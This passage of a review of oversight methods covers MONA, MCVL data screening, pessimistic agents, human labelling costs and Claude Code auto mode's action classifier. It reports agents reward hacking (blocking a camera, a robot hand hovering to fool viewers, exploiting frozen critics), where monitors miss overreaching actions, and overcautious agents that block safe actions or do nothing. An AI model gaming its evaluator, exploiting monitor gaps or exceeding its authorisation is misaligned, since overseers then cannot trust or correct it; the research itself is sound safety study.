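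Updating is therefore safest when the labels come from a source the agent can't affect, such as an exact checker or a person with a separate view of the results. When such labels are scarce, researchers have tried to limit what an agent can gain from the evaluator's errors.

### Approval of single steps

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method from 2025, targets hacks that take several steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies it in a small grid world where the agent is supposed to make one delivery, monitored by a camera. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can score twice.

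Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches this trick because the step that blocks the camera gets credit for the extra score that follows. MONA removes that credit. An overseer judges each action by looking ahead to its likely consequences, and the agent learns to maximise

Σ γᵏ Approval(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ), summed from k = 0 to h − 1,

where h is a short horizon. If h is 1, the agent learns only from the approval of the action it has just taken. Blocking the camera is then worthwhile only if the overseer approves of blocking the camera. The overseer's foresight replaces the agent's own, so the agent can still learn to take steps that pay off later.

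In the results released with the original work, an ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. An agent trained with MONA and an overseer that had exact knowledge of the environment hacked in 0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

MONA relies on the overseer being able to recognise a good step before seeing how it turns out. If the overseer instead waits for the outcome and approves whatever led to a high score, steps are again rewarded for their later outcomes, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Relying on the overseer's foresight also means that the agent won't learn even an excellent plan if its early steps look pointless to the overseer.

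Heath replaced the exact overseer with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a step came from a run with the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it came from a run with the hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time.

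This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. An agent that has barely learned to move boxes has little chance to block a camera, and an ordinary agent trained so briefly might not have hacked either. Heath acknowledges that too little training may partly explain the absence of hacking. Longer runs could produce good behaviour or hacking.

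MONA also optimises the agent against the evaluator, although only one step at a time. In the Game24 experiment, each update changed a single refinement step to raise a forward-looking critic's prediction, much as MONA changes each step to raise approval, and the model still exploited the frozen critic. Short horizons stop an agent from setting up a hack over several steps, but they don't correct an overseer that overrates a single action.

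### Screening data before the agent learns from it

Opryshko and colleagues use the evaluator as a check on learning instead of on actions. In their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), the agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward of each action, and the usual value estimates. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the software asks whether the agent should learn from that experience:

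1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both copies in a model of the environment, or in the environment itself.
3. It scores their behaviour with the current reward model and value estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

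In one test environment, the agent should push a box upwards. A faulty button gives a bonus of 5, but the agent has to push the box down to collect it repeatedly. The copy that trains on the bonus learns to push the box down. The current reward model does not yet assign reward to the button, so it gives that copy a low score, and the agent never learns from the bonus. In another version, where the agent can collect the bonus and still move the box up, MCVL accepts the experience.

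The evaluator therefore keeps learning, but it screens out data that would lead the agent to act against the evaluator's current standards. Comparing the agent before and after a single update, instead of training copies for longer, did not reliably prevent hacking. An agent's behaviour changes only once its value estimates are higher for the new behaviour, and by then the evaluator also rates it higher.

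If the evaluator's estimate of each copy's total reward is within ε of the true value by the designer's intended standard, MCVL is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower the true value by more than 2ε, and never to reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The bound is 2ε because each of the two estimates can be wrong by at most ε, which is similar to the argument for the pruning margin.

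The guarantee is limited because it covers only one experience at a time, so small harms from many accepted experiences could add up, and because ε can be large. With a discount factor of 0.95 and test runs of 30 steps, as in most of the grid worlds, the bound on ε is 15.7 times the reward model's worst error plus 0.21 times the worst error in the value estimates. If the reward model can be wrong by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the guarantee only rules out losses above about 3.1, even with perfect value estimates. The highest possible total on that scale is 20. In practice the comparison is probably more accurate than this, because the two copies share the same evaluator and many errors should cancel.

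MCVL was tested on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a different flaw in its reward. In all seven, its final performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward, which MCVL did not have access to. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

These results depend on starting with clean data. In the grid worlds, the agent first trained in a version without the flaw. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the bonus. In the box environment, MCVL hacked as much as an ordinary agent without this preparation. The researchers also give the example of a boat race in which the agent earns points for collecting boosts. If the reward model has already learned to reward boosts, MCVL won't stop the agent from collecting them forever instead of finishing the race.

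Changes in the environment's appearance can also cause the evaluator to make errors. One grid world contains a cell that the agent should avoid, but the faulty reward punishes it only when a supervisor is present. Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only how the grid looked, yet MCVL became less reliable at detecting harmful experiences. In another environment, the agent can step into a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered. MCVL worked there only when the researchers supplied an environment model that the bucket could not affect.

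Screening also makes the evaluator's mistakes harder to correct. If the designers fixed an error in the original reward, the new rewards would differ from the predictions. An agent trained on the new rewards might score badly by the old standard, and MCVL could then reject the correction for the same reason it rejects a hack.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the reward model after the initial training and letting the agent maximise its predictions without screening. In five of the seven environments, the agents did as well as those trained on the true reward. In the environment with the supervisor, however, performance collapsed, and nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. One run with the four-legged Ant robot resembled Game24, with predicted reward rising far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

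A fixed evaluator does not always fail. The reward model was accurate enough in the situations these agents reached, and they could exploit its errors only by finding them through actions in the environment, whereas the Game24 model could follow the gradient of the critic's score directly.

### Pessimism about what the data mean

The last approach accepts that several explanations may fit the agent's data. A pessimistic agent considers every world model that predicts its past observations and rewards nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy π that does best in the worst of them:

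max over π of min over M in 𝓜 of J_M(π),

where 𝓜 is the set of plausible models and J_M(π) is the total reward that model M predicts for the policy. Allowing models that fit slightly less well makes the agent more pessimistic.

Suppose the cleaning robot has always earned 10 for a clean floor, less 1 for effort, and has never hidden dirt under a rug. Its data fit both a model in which the reward depends on the floor and one in which it depends on the photograph. Cleaning is worth 9 in either model. Hiding the dirt takes no effort, so it is worth 10 if the reward depends on the photograph and 0 if it depends on the floor. If the robot thought the photograph model 95 per cent likely, hiding the dirt would have an expected value of 9.5, and an ordinary agent would choose it. The pessimistic robot compares the worst case for each action, which is 9 for cleaning and 0 for hiding the dirt, so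 it cleans.

In practice, a second network would act as an adversary by learning a world model that fits the data but predicts as little reward as possible for the agent. The agent would train inside that model, where it could try unfamiliar tricks without doing real harm and find that they earn nothing. To exploit this evaluator, the agent would need a trick that every plausible model overrates.

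The approach works only if the plausible models include one that treats the trick as bad. For example, past punishments for dishonesty are consistent with a model in which all dishonesty is punished, even when nobody detects it. But if that model fits slightly worse or is more complicated than its rivals, a strict limit could exclude it. The adversary also has to find the worst model. If the adversary is a neural network with gaps of its own, the agent may learn to exploit those gaps instead.

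Pessimism also blocks safe actions, because there is often some plausible way for an action to end badly. A simple form of pessimism is to veto an action whenever any one of ten monitors flags it. If each monitor independently flags 1 per cent of safe actions, together they block 9.6 per cent. In the extreme case, the agent finds no acceptable action and does nothing.

More data on harmless actions reduces this problem, because the adversary's model must fit that data. A pessimistic agent with a mentor can also provably do at least as well as the mentor. Another proposal is to be pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether an action deceives someone, and to use ordinary estimates for everything else.

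The case for the full method is mainly theoretical, although conservative safety critics apply a limited form of pessimism in practice.

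## How reliable human judgements are and what they cost to collect

A program can check answers to number puzzles like Game24, but for most tasks people have to provide an evaluator's labels. Their time is expensive, and their judgements can be wrong.

### How long labelling takes

To collect training data for a blocker like HIRL's, a person watches the agent until it has attempted enough catastrophes for the network to learn from. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

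C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time the person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The person therefore judged 166 × 120 = 19,920 observations, which took 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio ρ was this low only because a new agent often tries to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started watching then, the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break or 333 eight-hour working days.

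Training a monitor takes more human time when the agent is safer, because the person has to watch far more safe play to see a catastrophe, even though the catastrophe is just as easy to recognise. An agent that learns faster can also increase the time needed, because it stops making instructive mistakes sooner.

The same arithmetic applies to testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous actions, a developer must see it catch 299 in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. If one observation in 100,000 contains a dangerous action, a person labelling at the Pong rate would need about 277 days of continuous work to find 299.

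Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person can judge an observation in about 0.1 seconds at best. At that speed, overseeing the safer Pong agent would still take two weeks of continuous work, so larger savings have to come from changing N or ρ. People could explain why an action is catastrophic, so that the blocker learns more from each example. Developers could also train an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, or let the person take breaks while the agent is far from danger. Breaks are safe only if the software that calls the person back detects every new kind of danger. If the task can wait, the software could instead block every unfamiliar action until a person has judged it.

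### Labels from a learned simulator

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used a method called DROPJ to train a simulated racing car to stay off the grass. They first recorded 600 drives and trained a world model on them. A person then drove inside the world model for five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose to produce unsafe examples. The software cut these drives into short clips and showed them in pairs. The person said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which one was better.

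The answers become training targets for a reward model. If only the first clip is safe, the target is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, the target is 0.75. A tie gives 0.5. Safety therefore affects the reward model more than speed does. To drive, the car tries random sequences of actions in the world model and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

The best version needed 500 answers at just under 8 seconds each, or about 66 minutes of labelling. Asking about safety added less than a second per question. Of 600 pairs labelled for a consistency check, 325 contained an unsafe clip, so ρ was about 2 rather than 166 or 100,000. The trained car drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on preferences alone, but it slowed down on bends and scored somewhat lower.

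The 66 minutes do not include the original recordings. If those drives took about 30 seconds each, as the simulated ones did, they add five hours. The recordings also had to include some failures, or the world model could not have simulated any. For a real robot, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest arranging harmless failures, such as dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Their reward model serves as the objective for the car's planning rather than as a monitor that can veto actions, although the same safety answers could train such a monitor.

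In the same experiment, the car still drove well when the researchers corrupted 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips, because those answers only move the target between 0.25 and 0.75. Wrong answers about unsafe clips did much more damage. The method partly withstood an error rate of 10 per cent but broke down above 15 per cent.

A second person labelled the same pairs and disagreed with the first on 2 per cent of those with an unsafe clip and 23 per cent of the others. These percentages exclude every pair that either person skipped, including debatable cases that a monitor with a veto has to decide. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, because the simulated images were faulty or the case was debatable, and only one of them labelled another 32 of the pairs with an unsafe clip.

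### What evaluators cannot see

Two people can agree on a label and both be wrong if neither can see what happened. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, and people approved because the hand appeared to be holding it.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a way to learn from such mistaken feedback. The evaluators approved because they believed the hand was holding the ball. If the training software attributes their approval to what the hand actually did, it learns that people like hovering. With a model of the evaluators' beliefs, it could instead attribute the approval to holding the ball, and so learn what they want.

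The paper represents a belief as a list of numbers, each giving the strength of a feature the evaluator thinks is present. Suppose an evaluator gives a computer program 10 points if it works and subtracts 50 if it has a security hole. If the evaluator overlooks a hole in a working program, the program scores 10. Software that models the evaluator as having seen the hole will infer from this score that holes carry no penalty. If it instead models the hole as overlooked, it will infer nothing about holes. When the evaluator later notices a hole in another working program and scores it −40, the software can calculate the 50-point penalty and apply it to the first program as well.

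However, if evaluators never notice any holes, even a perfect model of their beliefs can't recover how much they would mind them. The model can also be wrong, and if it assumes that people overlooked something they had seen and accepted, the software will override a sound judgement. The paper is theoretical and demonstrates the idea only in toy examples, so it is still unclear how well anyone can model evaluators' beliefs in practice.

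A record of blocked and allowed actions has the same weakness. HIRL's overseers could see the whole game screen, but someone approving a coding agent's command may see only the command, not the files it will delete. Labels written by a model, like those used for StepSafe, also have this problem because they depend on what was in the model's input.

### Thought assessors and the first-person problem

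An evaluator could avoid some of these blind spots by judging the agent's plans instead of its visible behaviour. One proposal for future general-purpose AI uses "thought assessors", learned evaluators that each estimate one property of a plan the AI is considering. One assessor might estimate whether the plan involves deceiving someone, another whether it would change the AI's own motives, and another whether it would lead to a better solar panel. The AI could reject any plan that falls below a minimum on one of the safety scores. Simply adding up the scores would be dangerous, because a high score for the solar panel could outweigh a low score for deception.

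Developers would train the assessors on labelled examples, such as a large collection of videos marked wherever someone lies, helps or gets hurt. They would freeze the assessors before the AI started work, and perhaps return to the videos occasionally as the AI's understanding of the world changed.

The videos show other people, which creates what is called the first-person problem. A scene in which Alice lies to Bob can teach the AI to recognise a lie, but the developers want the AI to avoid lying itself. If it instead learns to object to anybody's lies, it might try to take control of people to stop them. No reliable method exists for turning examples of other people's behaviour into preferences about the AI's own behaviour.

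Developers could instead label the AI's own actions, but the AI would have to act first, and some of those actions may do harm. People can also label only the lies they detect, so their labels fit the rules "do not lie" and "do not get caught lying" equally well, just as approval of the robot hand fitted both grasping and hovering.

No set of examples covers every situation, so the proposal adds a detector for unfamiliar cases. It would look for signs such as high uncertainty in the assessors, new kinds of disagreement between them, or a plan that alternates between seeming good and bad as the AI considers different aspects of it. When the detector is triggered, the AI rejects the plan.

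Like a pessimistic agent, the AI may then do nothing. This is harmless except when inaction is dangerous, such as when the AI is flying an aeroplane that is on fire. But developers would be tempted to reduce the AI's caution until it became useful, and the remaining caution might not be enough.

The AI could ask a person about unfamiliar plans. A simple program could pause the AI and print its internal state, but people might be unable to interpret the billions of numbers. The AI could explain the difficulty much better if its own motives led it to ask for clarification, but the safeguard would then depend on the motives it was meant to check. Nobody has yet tested the whole scheme.

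### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, provides evidence about a monitor in everyday use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as a general-purpose model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted with fixed instructions rather than specially trained. The instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, some exceptions, and a description of the systems the user trusts. HIRL needed thousands of human labels to build its blocker, whereas Anthropic's account mentions labelled actions only for testing and tuning.

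The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic reports these results:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

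The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through more dangerous actions. The 17 per cent miss rate represents nine of only 52 cases, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 9 to 30 per cent. The test set is small because real dangerous actions are rare and someone has to recognise and record each one. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the set excludes dangers that nobody noticed.

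In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but inferred more permission from the user's words than the user had given. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes does not permit overwriting the project's shared history.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach it. In Anthropic's tests, showing it this text made it worse at catching actions that went too far. But without that text, if the agent cancels a computing job by number, the classifier may not be able to tell whose job it is.

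Anthropic later supplied some missing context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with attacks designed to get past it. After these and other changes, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

### Why most blocks can be false alarms

How much a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent matters depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions include 100 dangerous ones, of which the classifier blocks 83. It also blocks 0.4 per cent of the 999,900 safe actions, or about 4,000, so only about 2 per cent of its blocks are correct.

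The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects this result, because the share of correct blocks is about 2 per cent at either end of the interval for the 52 cases. False alarms matter much more. With the first stage alone, only about 1 block in 900 would be correct.

Blocking can be worthwhile even when 98 per cent of blocks are mistaken. In this example the classifier makes 48 needless blocks for each dangerous action it stops, so blocking is worthwhile if a dangerous action is more than 48 times as harmful as a needless block. In Claude Code a needless block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. If each block were replaced by a question to the user, 98 per cent of the questions would be about safe actions, and the user would soon expect the answer to be yes.

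### People and the classifier compared

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who blocked every dangerous action and nothing else would approve 99.99 per cent.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. They refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures for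 the disagreements make it possible to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16, so some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89 to only 89.6 per cent.

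The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline supports Anthropic's claim about habitual clicking far better than the approval rate does.

The testers in the study were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and knew less about what a command might destroy. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and auto mode might do worse on subtler ones. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm figures from the study, and a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The results show that auto mode is better than people working through a stream of prompts, but not that it is better than an expert carefully reviewing one important command. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes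 changes to live systems.

Anthropic also used a model, rather than people, to grade harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This agrees with the study, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

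### Limits that the user never stated

Auto mode did much worse in tests where the user's request left unclear what was allowed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as clearing out old files. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Ji and colleagues point out that this does not contradict Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent, because the tasks were different.

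Part of the problem was that the classifier doesn't review every type of action. Even among the actions it did review, it missed 70 per cent of those that went too far and blocked 32 per cent of the permitted ones. A monitor's coverage can be extended, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it began including reinforcement learning runs in the monitoring of its own agents.

A later study explains many of these errors. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents' automatic checkers approved 54, 93 and 80 per cent of the forbidden actions. Claude Code's checker, by then the newer Claude Sonnet 5, also gave different verdicts from run to run. It made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three rounds on the same 24 forbidden actions.

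Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke an unstated rule that the checker had no way of knowing. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

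Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the decision threshold could not have achieved. Stronger models did not help Codex or Qwen Code. A stronger model cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to judge the flagged actions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

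How much extra information helped also depended on whether the checker was told the rules. Knowing who owns a file, for example, helps only if the checker knows that ownership matters. In a separate test of nine models, showing them the output of the agent's tools left the miss rate at around 60 per cent when the requests didn't state the rules, but cut it from 9 to 2 per cent when they did.

Users often know what they meant by an ambiguous request, which gives them an advantage over any checker. The testers in Anthropic's study lacked this advantage because the projects were not theirs. A fairer comparison would ask people to review commands in their own work, but staging dangerous commands there would be harder.

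When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the rules stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The rules thus prevented more forbidden actions by guiding the agents than by improving the checkers, which still missed between 8 and 26 per cent of the forbidden actions from the earlier runs. But Yang and colleagues copied the rules from the answer key, so no rule was missing. Real users would have to think of the rules in advance, and the study did not measure how much work that would take or what happens when they leave one out.
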